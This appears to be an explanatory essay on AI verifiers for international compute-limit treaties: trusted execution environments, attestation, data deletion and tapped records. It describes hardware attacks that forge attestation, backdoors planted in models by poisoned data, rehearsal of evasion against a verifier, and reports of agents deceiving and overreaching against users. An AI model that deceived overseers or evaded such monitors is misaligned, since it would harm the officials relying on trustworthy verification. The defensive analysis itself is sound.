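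A verifier that has no tools and can only answer questions has little opportunity to overreach, but it could still deceive. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue collects only bad cases, so it can't show how common deception is, and its agents were carrying out tasks rather than answering a fixed question about logs.

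A written record of the verifier's reasoning might expose a false answer, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the reasoning of its advanced Astra model can reveal about potential misbehaviour. States that used a commercial model would also need their own rules for reporting incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement from OpenAI that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events.

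### Separating finding from enforcing

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states comply with nuclear agreements. It mostly leaves enforcement to other states, chiefly by reporting apparent violations to the UN Security Council. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also separates checking from enforcement. If each "yes" automatically stopped a site's chips, and one in 500 of the weekly checks gave a false "yes", the states would shut down about two innocent data centres a year.

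When findings are ambiguous, officials can start with a milder response, such as asking for clarification, opening a focused investigation, demanding a temporary pause or imposing partial penalties. Choosing among these involves judging the other government's intentions and the risk of escalation, which officials can't do from a data centre's logs alone.

Some intermediate arrangements connect verification to the chips without giving the inspecting party sole control. The hardware could require several parties to approve any enforcement action, or a few of the host's chips could issue the licences that its other chips need to keep running. The inspecting party would monitor the licensing chips and know about each licence, but it could not refuse one. Sabotage of the licensing chips could leave the host without licences, so it would want backups in secure locations.

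If enforcement is kept separate from the verifier, a correct "yes" may not lead to any action. If the two states were the United States and China, either could veto action in the Security Council. But the injured state could end its own restraint without the council's permission, so the threat of losing the agreement would still deter cheating.

Officials who receive only a one-word verdict may also come to approve whatever the verifier reports. Branwen describes human overseers who lose the skill to check automated decisions, and sees signs that operational pressure is leading the people who supervise American drones to approve decisions without really checking them. The agreement could require that, before either government imposes a penalty, a different model checks the same committed records and the host has a few days to disclose the reasoning behind the verdict.

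## Letting both sides inspect the verifier

The verifier's design specifies a fixed question, a short set of answers and a list of powers it is denied. Each state needs to know that the verifier checking its data centres matches this design, and the host needs to know before it hands over a week of logs. There are six things to inspect.

| What to inspect | How the two states can check it | What stays uncertain |
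|---|---|---|
| Specification | Both read and sign it | Ambiguous wording |
| Source code | Both read it line by line | Bugs that neither side notices |
| Compiled program | Each builds it from the source and compares | Whether the build tools are honest |
| Model weights | Compare fingerprints, then test the model | How the model treats logs nobody tried |
| Hardware | Check certificates, take samples apart | Changes to the chips that stay in use |
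| Match between design and device | Remote attestation | Whether the signing key is still secret |

### From source code to a signed report

People read source code, but a processor runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. Reading the source is therefore of little use unless both sides know that the running program was compiled from it. This is hard to establish with ordinary tools, because two builds of the same source often differ in trivial ways, such as an embedded date. Engineers can remove these differences to get a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Each state can then compile the verifier on its own computers and hash the result. If the two hashes match, both states know which source code the hash corresponds to.

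Remote attestation shows whether a particular machine is running the program with that hash. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure for a company and an outside evaluator. For the two states, a weekly check would go roughly like this:

1. The machine starts up. Each layer of software, beginning with the firmware, hashes the next layer before handing control to it, so the hashes cover everything that runs.
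2. The machine generates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one to itself.
3. Each state asks for a report and sends a nonce, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The processor puts the hashes, the nonce and the public key into a report. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
5. Each state checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those it calculated at home.
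6. If everything matches, the host encrypts its logs with the public key, and only the machine that made the report can decrypt them.

Neither state has to take the other's word. One honest engineer can expose a substituted program by compiling the code and getting a different hash. A large model also needs graphics processors (GPUs), which now support attestation too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell GPUs issue their own attestation reports and that the hardware encrypts the links between chips.

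The lowest layers of the software, including the processor's microcode, are closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because users already rely on the manufacturer to vouch for the signature, and because every customer gets the same code, so a cloud operator can't use it to target one victim. This should reassure a company worried about its cloud operator, but it is much less reassuring to a state worried about the manufacturer's government.

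The build tools are another weak point. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) warns that a malicious compiler would defeat the whole chain even if every hash matched. The two states would have to inspect the compiler as carefully as the verifier.

### What organisations have managed so far

The demonstration that Harack cites, run in 2024 by OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic, used stand-ins for the secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the small open model GPT-2 replaced Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential tests. A researcher could write test code using mock versions of both. Anthropic and the institute then reviewed and signed the code, and a TEE with an NVIDIA H100 GPU ran it. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, but moving the files, running the test and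 returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real test.

AVERI's 2026 test of a Gemini model protected real secrets on both sides, but Trask and colleagues list gaps in the inspection. Nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code that runs the model, because removing Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. The operating system's source is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because private signing keys go into them. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation report. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the machine, and a rival state could hardly accept a host in all three roles.

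The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues is closer to what a treaty would need, because its design makes the software image and build scripts public so that anyone can rebuild the test environment. The TEE runs the audit, produces one overall result, and signs a statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data. The statement goes into a public log.

They tried it with 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks, using a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. It ran at 1.84 tokens a second against 202, so a 10,000-token analysis would have taken an hour and a half. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. The TEE only about doubled the price, and most of the remaining increase came from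 running on ordinary processors. By 2026 AVERI could use a GPU with TEE support, which removes most of that penalty.

### Weights that nobody can read

Reproducible builds and attestation establish which software is running. That is nearly enough for ordinary code, but neither side can predict a neural network's answers by reading its weights. Imamura traces the general point that a hash identifies a program but does not guarantee how it behaves to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble.

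The two states would worry most about a backdoor, a behaviour trained into the model that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. It is like the hidden switch in the warhead instruments, but it is stored in the model's weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

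Finding so few documents by sampling is hard. If a training set held a billion documents and inspectors read a million at random, they would have about a 22% chance of drawing at least one of the 250, and would still have to recognise it. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. This is a problem for a verifier, because larger models are probably also better at understanding unfamiliar software.

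Detection is still poor, and its success depends on what the attacker has planted. Banerjee and Aarne think that systematic bias is relatively easy to find. Testers could give the verifier the same logs labelled as coming from each state in turn, which would reveal whether it favours one side. A backdoor is much harder to find by testing because the testers have to find its trigger. A random 64-bit trigger would have about 18 quintillion possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years.

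Researchers can also search the weights for malicious patterns. Banerjee and Aarne list this with three other defences: securing the computers used for training, auditing the training data, and monitoring the model in use. They describe all four as significantly underdeveloped. They also discuss "secret loyalties", in which a model works for someone's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and agency for this, but might gain them in the near future.

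An agreement could make triggers less reliable even if nobody can find them. Before the model reads the host's software, an ordinary program could strip out the comments and rename the variables, which would destroy many simple triggers but not those that depend on the structure of the code. It would also remove useful clues, since a variable called "learning_rate" is a good sign that a program trains something.

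### Open and closed models

If both states hold the weights, the host can adjust its records until its own copy of the verifier answers "no". If the real check then gives the same answer, nobody outside ever sees the logs. The auditor in a box design picks a model at random, which is meant to reduce this risk. Ordinary test results would be weak evidence of how well the verifier resists such tampering, because the people who write ordinary logs aren't trying to fool it.

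A closed model makes rehearsal harder, but one side has to trust whoever made it. The host can't rule out that a model made by the inspecting party will answer "yes" on command, and the inspecting party can't rule out that a model made by the host will answer "no".

Imamura proposes a middle way, called property-based attestation, in which an inspector learns that a secret program has passed certain tests without seeing the program. It uses two further programs, each running in a TEE, which both sides can inspect:

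- The builder compiles the secret source code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the finished program.
- The auditor runs agreed tests on the same source and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the results.

When the secret program later runs, the inspector gets its hash through ordinary attestation. The builder's statement links that hash to the source, and the auditor's statement links the source to the test results. Model weights don't need compiling, so for them the auditor's statement is enough, and it could contain benchmark scores. The working prototype only checks the syntax of a Python script, scans it for security problems and signs the findings.

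A developer could run many audits and present only the favourable ones. Imamura proposes that the party relying on the results prescribe the tests in advance, which a treaty could easily do. The larger limitation is that test results are evidence only about the kind of logs tested. A secret model with a backdoor could still receive a certificate that it classified 99% of an agreed set of logs correctly. The host's intelligence service might also steal the model's weights, and the host could then rehearse evading the model while the inspecting party still believed that it couldn't.

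A majority gate over five models would reduce dependence on any one developer, but rival states may struggle to agree on five independent developers. They could start with two models, one from each state, and have the gate release "yes" or "no" only when both models give that answer, and "cannot tell" otherwise. Neither state alone could then produce a false "yes" or "no". Each could also keep its own model's weights secret, so the host would have no copy of the other side's model to rehearse against.

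However, the two-model rule would let either state block a verdict. The host's model could turn every correct "yes" about its own sites into "cannot tell", and the inspecting party's model could do the same to every "no". A third model would break the deadlock, but its maker would decide every case on which the two states' models gave opposite answers. It may be better to use the two-model rule to count disagreements. If one state's model repeatedly disagrees with the other model about that state's own sites, the other state has grounds to ask for a human inspection.

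### Secret tests in an open machine

The inspecting party may have secrets too. A host that has read a test could prepare for it, and Harack points out that some tests are also sensitive in themselves. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may have to contain knowledge about them. At the data centres, the inspecting party might want to hide which features of a job it finds suspicious. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use the term "mutual privacy" for protecting the secrets of both the AI developer and the outside evaluator.

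This conflicts with a specification that both sides can read. Trask and colleagues suggest a compromise for code. Each party shows most of its code and blacks out the sensitive parts. Software inside the TEE then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. For example, a hidden passage could multiply numbers or compare pieces of text, but it couldn't open a network connection. This approach assumes that any program can be broken down into operations too basic to contain trade secrets.

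The host would know that hidden code could not copy its logs to the outside, but not what that code was checking for. A hidden rule could answer "yes" whenever the logs mentioned a certain military project, while using only approved functions and releasing only a permitted word. The approved list would not stop the verifier from answering a different question, because it only limits where data can go.

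The states could deal with this by hiding only the code that chooses which jobs the verifier examines closely. The code that defines a violation and adds up the computation would stay open. The inspecting party could also give the host a cryptographic commitment to its hidden rules before each check, then disclose those rules a year later, after replacing them. The host could then confirm that the rules had stuck to the agreed question, though it might discover an abuse a year late. Delayed disclosure wouldn't work for tests that contain dangerous knowledge.

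### Attacks on the sealed processor

Attestation can be trusted only if the key that signs the reports stays secret. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server and uses a device costing less than $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. Someone with an attestation key can forge a report for a machine that is running other software. The researchers also used the extracted keys to defeat the protections on NVIDIA's GPUs.

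Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) discusses TEE.fail together with Battering RAM, another physical attack from 2025, and concludes that a robust fix would require changes to the processor hardware and that, as of 2026, waiting for one is not realistic.

Later attacks have been cheaper or have needed no special device. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from parts costing $159. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it and can do everything else in software. On Intel's system, the researchers used it to make a rogue virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. In November 2026, another team's attack, Mior, achieved a similar forgery on an AMD processor. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that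 Mior needs control of the server's basic software and an add-on card, and that it opened up the protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. Skyfall, an attack published the same week, can read secrets but not forge attestation reports. AMD has prepared fixes for both and planned to send server makers the firmware for Mior in December.

The connection to the TEE is another weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which a client could verify a genuine machine and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The two states could largely avoid the problem by delivering the logs through a cable that both can see from end to end.

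Companies mostly rely on keeping attackers away from the server. Sakurai would strengthen this with a certificate that is signed by the organisation managing the machine and tied to the unique identity of the machine's processor. A remote user could then confirm that a report came from a guarded data centre rather than a machine in an attacker's possession. Checking the certificate adds about five milliseconds. The scheme assumes that nobody with physical access to the guarded machine is an attacker.

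In a treaty, the party with physical access to the verifier may well be the attacker. If the machine stands at the host's site, the host could forge its reports by running a substitute program that outputs "no" every week. If the inspecting party keeps the machine, it could try to read the host's logs from the memory. Imamura recommends hosting the verifier with a neutral third party that has no incentive to cheat, and names cloud providers as natural candidates. That works for two companies, but a cloud provider based in the United States or China would hardly count as neutral between those two countries, so the jointly built data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would suit them better. A design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tries to avoid needing chips that both sides trust.

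### Which rivals could rely on it

Computing inside TEEs is sold as "confidential computing". Harack thinks it is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, including commercial models, and that AI companies and safety institutes could already use it at scale. According to Trask and colleagues, the guarantee holds if the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer don't collude against the user. Two competing companies, or a company and its regulator, can usually accept that assumption.

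The attacks of 2025 and 2026 support Harack's warning against relying on it to stop a great power. Academic teams carried them out with modest equipment, and a state could spend far more and put pressure on a manufacturer in its own territory. Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA did not intend the protections on its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

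The states also couldn't settle the matter by examining the chips. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking dozens apart doesn't guarantee that the ones left in use are unaltered. Random sampling helps when cheating would require altering many chips, but a single altered chip inside the verifier might be enough to expose a host's logs. The states could jointly supervise manufacturing, but that would reveal some of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Inspectors can reliably image older, single-layer chips, but these are much slower.

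The states might instead use hardware from both sides. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) lists a TEE from the Chinese company Hygon alongside those of AMD, Intel and Arm. Schnabl and colleagues point out that repeating an audit on several kinds of TEE lets each party choose which attestation to believe, but also puts the secret data into all of them, so breaking any one is enough to leak it. Each additional kind of hardware therefore helps the inspecting party, which cares most about a correct answer, but increases the host's risk of a leak.

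A sealed room would make this tradeoff easier. The processors would have no network connection, and data could leave only through the deterministic gate, running on an old chip that both sides have examined. A compromised processor could then send out only one of three words. The states could run each check on American and Chinese hardware side by side and release "cannot tell" if the results differed. A compromised processor might still store the logs until someone came to collect them, so the host would have to track every chip and disk after the check.

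## Deleting the data, or never holding it

When a check ends, a week of the host's logs is still inside the verifier's machine. If the machine kept them, someone could use them to answer new questions without going back to the data centre or asking the host for anything. The logs would also reveal more as AI models improved. A 2030 model might work out a laboratory's training method from records that a 2026 model could only sort into training and other work.

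### What a check leaves behind

The host's data could survive a check in at least five places:

- the input files, including any backups;
- working memory, which holds the text the model is reading and its intermediate calculations;
- the verifier's own logs and crash reports, which may quote the input;
- cached results, such as a search index of the host's code;
- the model's weights, if the system lets them change.

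The weights are the easiest to deal with. The machine can load them from a read-only copy, and both states can compare the hash before every check.

An ordinary delete command can leave data recoverable. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) tested deletion in AI assistants that keep long-term notes on their users. They planted secrets in conversations, had a model write notes on those conversations, and then told the system to forget the messages containing the secrets. An attacker with all the system's files and current keys could still recover 70 of 71 secrets. Copies can survive in the model's notes, unused database pages, the search index and backups. The delete function in mem0, an open-source memory program, also wrote the old text of each deleted note into a history table.

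### Why deletion is hard to prove

Copying a file does not change it, so examining the original, or the storage it was erased from, can't reveal whether another copy exists. A proof of erasure can show at most that a particular device is empty now. To be confident that nothing left the device earlier, the host has to rely on the sealed room, the lack of a network connection and the gate.

| Method | What the host has to assume | What it can miss |
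|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | The memory is volatile and stays off long enough | Disks and firmware chips |
| Destroy the encryption key | The system encrypted everything, and no copy of the key exists | Plain data that someone copied earlier |
| Fill the memory with noise and test it | The host knows the machine's full capacity, and no other device is helping it | Space that the operating system needs |
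| Destroy the hardware | These are the parts that did the work | Copies on other hardware |

Unlike disks, ordinary working memory loses its contents without power, usually within seconds, although chilling the chips can preserve the data for much longer. A verifier that has no disks, starts from a read-only copy and shuts down after each check would therefore avoid much of the problem.

In early 2025 Shumailov and colleagues wrote that the secure modes of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs had no mechanism to ensure statelessness, so operators had to isolate the chips and switch them off and on again. The paper calls this expensive, which it is for a company serving customers all day, but it hardly matters for a machine that runs a few checks a week.

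Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, looked more closely at the H100 and found that it does erase data. When software frees a block of memory, the driver sends signed commands to a security processor on the chip, which overwrites the block with zeros. That processor can also trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before it becomes visible to the rest of the server. But the processor can't encrypt its replies, so an attacker who controls the server could manipulate the signals that report a finished wipe. Most of the firmware is also closed. The chip probably does erase the data, but an outside party can't reliably confirm it.

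Newer chips mainly encrypt more of the path that data travels. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a direct encrypted link between processor and GPU, though Gu and colleagues note that a later driver release still passed encrypted data through a shared buffer. According to NVIDIA's release notes, one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, also encrypts traffic to its external memory. NVIDIA says its Rubin platform has the first TEE that covers a whole rack, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the platform encrypts every connection between the chips. These features protect data from outsiders while the machine is using it, but they don't prove that the machine no longer holds it afterwards, so the two states should still cut the power.

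### Destroying a key

If the data on a disk was only ever there in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including backups that everyone has forgotten about. But giving each file its own key isn't enough, because a model's notes on a file have keys of their own. In the tests by Ameur and colleagues, the attacker still recovered 67 of the 71 secrets under such a scheme. Their own system, Linera, calculates the key for each note from the keys of everything the model could see when writing it:

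$$k_{\text{note}}=\text{KDF}(k_1\,\|\,k_2\,\|\cdots\|\,k_m\,\|\,r).$$

KDF is a function that derives new keys from old ones, $k_1$ to $k_m$ are the keys of the model's inputs, and $r$ is a secret value belonging to the note. Once the system destroys one input's key, nobody can recompute the key of any note derived from that input. After this deletion, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

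However, Linera also destroys notes the model wrote with the forgotten message in view, even if they didn't use it. Forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the notes when the model wrote them from whole conversations, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. This doesn't matter for a verifier that deletes everything, which can use a single key for the whole check. But the running total that helps to catch a run split over many weeks depends on every log, so it would be deleted too unless the specification exempts it.

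Destroying a key doesn't erase unencrypted data that someone copied earlier, or information already stored in the model's weights. The host also has to believe that the key is gone, and a 32-byte key is even easier to copy than a week of logs. But the key is small enough that the states could keep it in a single guarded chip.

### Filling the memory with noise

A proof of secure erasure lets the host check that a machine has erased its data without relying on the machine's own report. The host makes the machine fill its entire memory with data that it can't compress, then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each answer. If the machine had kept the old data, it wouldn't have had room for all of the new data. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) reports the first tests of several of these protocols on real low-cost devices. The protocols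 were feasible, although slow devices could take several seconds, and no protocol was best in every setting.

AI servers have far more memory to fill. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes tests by the hardware firm Amodo, which wants to use the method to catch hosts that hide data on their own clusters. Sending the 500 terabytes of noise needed for a rack would take two to three hours on a fast link. Amodo instead sends a short seed, from which the machine calculates the noise as a long series of hashes, each depending on earlier ones.

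The machine could cheat by throwing a value away and recalculating it when asked. To prevent this, recalculating a value has to take more hashes than the machine can compute before the deadline. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond and measured 40.9 million hashes a second on the main processor:

$$40.9\times10^{6}\times0.001=40{,}900<65{,}536.$$

The number on the right is the minimum number of hashes needed to recalculate a value in Amodo's scheme.

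A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and an attached disk this way. From measurements on a server with H200 GPUs, samdorey estimates that wiping a tray of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks. Including the disks could raise that to more than 24 hours. When Amodo completely filled a one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, it averaged about 160. A single machine that checked one state's ten sites every week would have less than 17 hours for each, which gives the states another reason to leave out the disks.

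The machine also has to wipe everything at once, or it could move the old data from one part to another during the test. Even with a one-millisecond deadline, it could retrieve the data from another server's memory, which takes only one or two microseconds according to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The host would therefore want to see every cable unplugged before the test.

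Some memory also has to hold the wiping software. Samdorey thinks this can be less than one gibibyte in total. That is small for a server, but one gibibyte is about 8.6 billion bits and could hold far more secret data than a year of the verifier's answers, which can carry at most about 1,650 bits. Cutting the power after the test should clear most of what the wipe leaves behind.

Destroying the hardware makes such tests unnecessary. The states could reasonably destroy a single disk, or the whole machine when the agreement ends, though not a rack of GPUs after each of 1,040 checks. Destruction also removes any evidence of tampering, so the inspecting party may want to examine the machine first.

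### Leaving the records with the host

The host has less to fear if its records never leave the building. Naci Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes to separate collecting evidence from examining it.

Devices called network taps sit on the cables between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They hash the traffic in slices without interpreting it, and send only the hashes to the inspecting party. The host keeps the plain records, along with a list of what it says each stretch of traffic contains.

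The host has no reason to trust a tap that the inspecting party built, so a fibre splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends. The host recalculates the hashes to check that the tap has added nothing. The tap attaches no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. The host's equipment also receives the tap's light signal and sends the same data on as a new signal, which removes anything hidden in the timing or wavelength of the original. A second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the tap, so the inspecting party can check that the host passed on the right hashes.

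Later, the parties examine a sample:

1. The inspecting party chooses some of the hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link into an air-gapped room at the host's site.
2. The host supplies the records that match those hashes.
3. At least three computers each rebuild the files, repeat the claimed computation and apply the agreed test. The host trusts one of them, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third party supplies the third.
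4. If the computers agree, a disclosure in the agreed format leaves the room, and both sides see it.

A host that can't produce a matching record has failed the check. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the parties investigate, because the cause may be a technical fault. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties also investigate.

This design has no chip that both sides must trust. Each state relies on its own computer, and a computer rigged to produce a false result can't get it released because the other computers' results won't match. Both sides do have to trust the splitters, one-way links and enclosures. The simplest splitter is strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Like the bubble detectors in the warhead comparison, it has no electronics that could hide a switch.

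Repeating the host's computations requires fast AI chips, which both sides may distrust. A small trusted computer can give such a chip the inputs of a computation but withhold the host's claimed result, then compare the chip's result with the claimed one. The chip can't copy a result it hasn't received, so it has to do the computation.

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record among $n$ random samples is

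$$P=1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, 300 samples give a chance of about 95%. In the running example, the lower weekly threshold of $5\times10^{22}$ FLOP was about 1% of a site's output. If every sample represented the same amount of computation, 300 samples would therefore probably include part of an undeclared run of that size, but the test would still have to identify that part as training.

Training is harder for this architecture to cover, which is a serious gap for a treaty about training runs. In Cankaya's example, a finished model answers a request, and the request and answer cross the tapped cable as readable text. Servers that are training a model exchange far more data among themselves, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or handle much faster internal connections.

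The hardware is also unfinished. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a gateway for the tapped cables and estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Even a finished system would leak slightly, because the inspecting party's computer could disagree with the others on purpose, and each such fault would send out one bit. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

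The sampled records, and perhaps the model's weights, still enter a computer that the inspecting party trusts and the host does not. The states would have to wipe that computer and keep it from leaving the site intact. This is a much smaller task than deleting a full week of logs, since the room might hold only three racks.

Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the plain records out of the inspecting party's computers, and Cankaya would switch to them if they become practical. One existing system takes about 800 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and no one has solved the problem of reproducing AI chips' rounding errors in them.

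### When deletion destroys evidence

If the logs were deleted after every check, the two states could do little about a disputed result except accuse each other. A host that has received a false "yes" needs the logs to clear itself. After a correct "yes", the injured state needs them to convince anyone else. Engineers need them to find out why the verifier made a mistake. Cankaya points out that a hash mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, faulty software or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray.

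Cankaya also wants to keep old records so that newer software can re-examine them, because a cheat can't predict what that software will detect. This would make cheating much riskier, but it would also expose an honest host to the danger that deletion is supposed to prevent, since newer software could just as easily search the records for something other than cheating.

One compromise is for the host to keep the encrypted evidence while the inspecting party keeps only the fingerprints. The host can't alter the records without being caught, but it could destroy them. The agreement should therefore count an unexplained loss as a failed check. A gap in the original monitoring produces only "cannot tell", but a host that loses records has already shown that it had them, and it could have protected them against fire by storing a second copy at another site.

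Alternatively, the states could encrypt the logs so that only a program signed by both sides can decrypt them. The inspecting party or a neutral body could then store the encrypted file, so the host could not withhold it. But the encryption would depend on keys inside a sealed processor, and the attacks of 2025 and 2026 defeated such protection with cheap equipment. A rival that held the file could keep trying to decrypt it for decades. And if a later government signed a second program under pressure, that program could use years of old logs to answer a new question.

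Leaving the logs with the host therefore seems better for rival states. If the inspecting party has hidden some of its rules, the verifier's record of its reasoning would contain both sides' secrets, so joint decryption would still be useful for that record.

### What to keep from the 20 data centres

| Item | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and code | Host, with a separate key for each site and week | 26 weeks |
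| Record of the verifier's reasoning | Host, under joint decryption if it contains hidden rules | 26 weeks |
| Weekly totals of undeclared training | Host; the inspecting party has fingerprints | 26 weeks |
| Answers, fingerprints and attestation reports | Both states | Indefinitely |
| Data inside the verifier's machine | Nobody | Until the wipe that follows each check |

A 26-week retention period would cover a 20-week run and leave six weeks to raise a dispute. A dispute would extend the period only for the records it concerns. Any repeat check during that time would have to use the original question and would count against the query budget. The answers have no deletion deadline because nobody could prove that a government had deleted 1,040 short words.

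The weekly totals allow the verifier to check for a split run without storing anything between checks. Before each check, the host calculates how much undeclared training the site has done and gives the inspecting party a hash of that total combined with a long random value. Without the random value, someone could find the total by hashing every plausible number and seeing which one matched. The verifier outputs "cannot tell" if the host's total is lower than the verifier's own. At later checks, the host has to supply the earlier totals from all ten of its sites again. The verifier adds them up, compares the sum with the agreed amount for a whole run, and deletes them.

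The states would have to write this sum into the specification. If each of ten sites used 1% of its normal output for small undeclared experiments, the sum would pass $10^{25}$ FLOP after about 21 weeks, even if no forbidden run had taken place. A high total should therefore lead to "cannot tell" and a conversation between officials, and should never be enough on its own for a "yes".

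## What the limits cost in detection

An inspector with free access to the 20 data centres would catch some violations that a narrow verifier misses. Rowstron came closest to measuring that loss by putting the same questions to a restricted system and to a tool that could read everything.

### An audit of 21 research codebases

Rowstron's system, Agentic Witnessing, has three AI agents. The host's agent holds a private collection of files and lists them, searches them or hands one over on request. The AI verifier makes those requests from inside a TEE. The inspecting party's agent breaks a broad question into narrow true-or-false questions for the verifier, choosing each one based on earlier answers. The verifier replies true, false, unsure or error and never explains its answer.

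The host sets two limits, for example 40 questions per session and 50 file requests per question. It also has to give the verifier a hash of every file at the start, so it can't change a file during the session.

Rowstron took 21 published computer science papers whose code was on GitHub, treated the code as secret, and had the system answer five questions about each:

- Does the code implement what the paper describes?
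- Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
- Does the code seem complete, and is there evidence that it works?
- Is it of production quality, or a good prototype?
- Are its cryptographic functions correct?

An audit took between about 20 and 85 minutes. On average it used 38 narrow questions, or nearly eight for each broad one.

The answer to the first two questions should normally be "yes", and 37 of the 42 answers were. Rowstron checked the other five, and they seemed correct. In one case, the repository lacked the operating system changes that the paper's method depends on. As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase, and all 42 answers were "no".

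That control was easy, because a wrong paper differs from the code in almost every respect, while a state hiding a training run would make its records look as normal as possible. An early draft of Rowstron's own paper provided a harder test. It described limits on the number of questions before the code had them, and the system reported that they were missing, but nobody was trying to hide the gap.

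The other three questions are only about the code, so swapping the paper should not have changed the answers, but 18 of the 63 (29%) did change. (Rowstron's figure of less than 20% is right only if the total is all 105 answers.) Eight of the changes were on the cryptography question, which sounds the most factual of the three. Rowstron thinks the changed answers were mostly borderline cases and advises people to read the full verdict instead of relying on one word. Two rival states would see only the one-word answer, so they would need a question with fewer borderline cases.

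For the comparison, Rowstron gave the code, the papers and all five questions to Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool. Its answers matched the restricted system's on all 42 answers to the first two questions. They differed on 11 of the other 63, though in three of those the one-word answer was the same and only the reasons differed. This suggests that the restrictions do little to reduce detection when the question is concrete. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tool had also received the restricted system's verdicts, both systems used the same Gemini model and could have made the same mistakes, and nobody checked every answer by hand.

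Two of the disagreements show how the restrictions can cause errors. In one repository, the full-access tool found that the source files were empty skeletons. The restricted system had correctly answered that this code didn't implement the paper, but it then called the code complete, because it carries nothing over from one question to the next. In another repository, the restricted system reported that documentation and a list of required software were missing, but the full-access tool found both. When the restricted system reports a file missing, the inspecting party can't tell whether the file doesn't exist or the narrow search overlooked it.

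The restrictions also made the audits slower. The restricted audits took about 19 and a half hours in total, while Gemini CLI, with occasional hints from a person, got through all the codebases in under two hours. The slower audits would still easily be fast enough for a weekly check.

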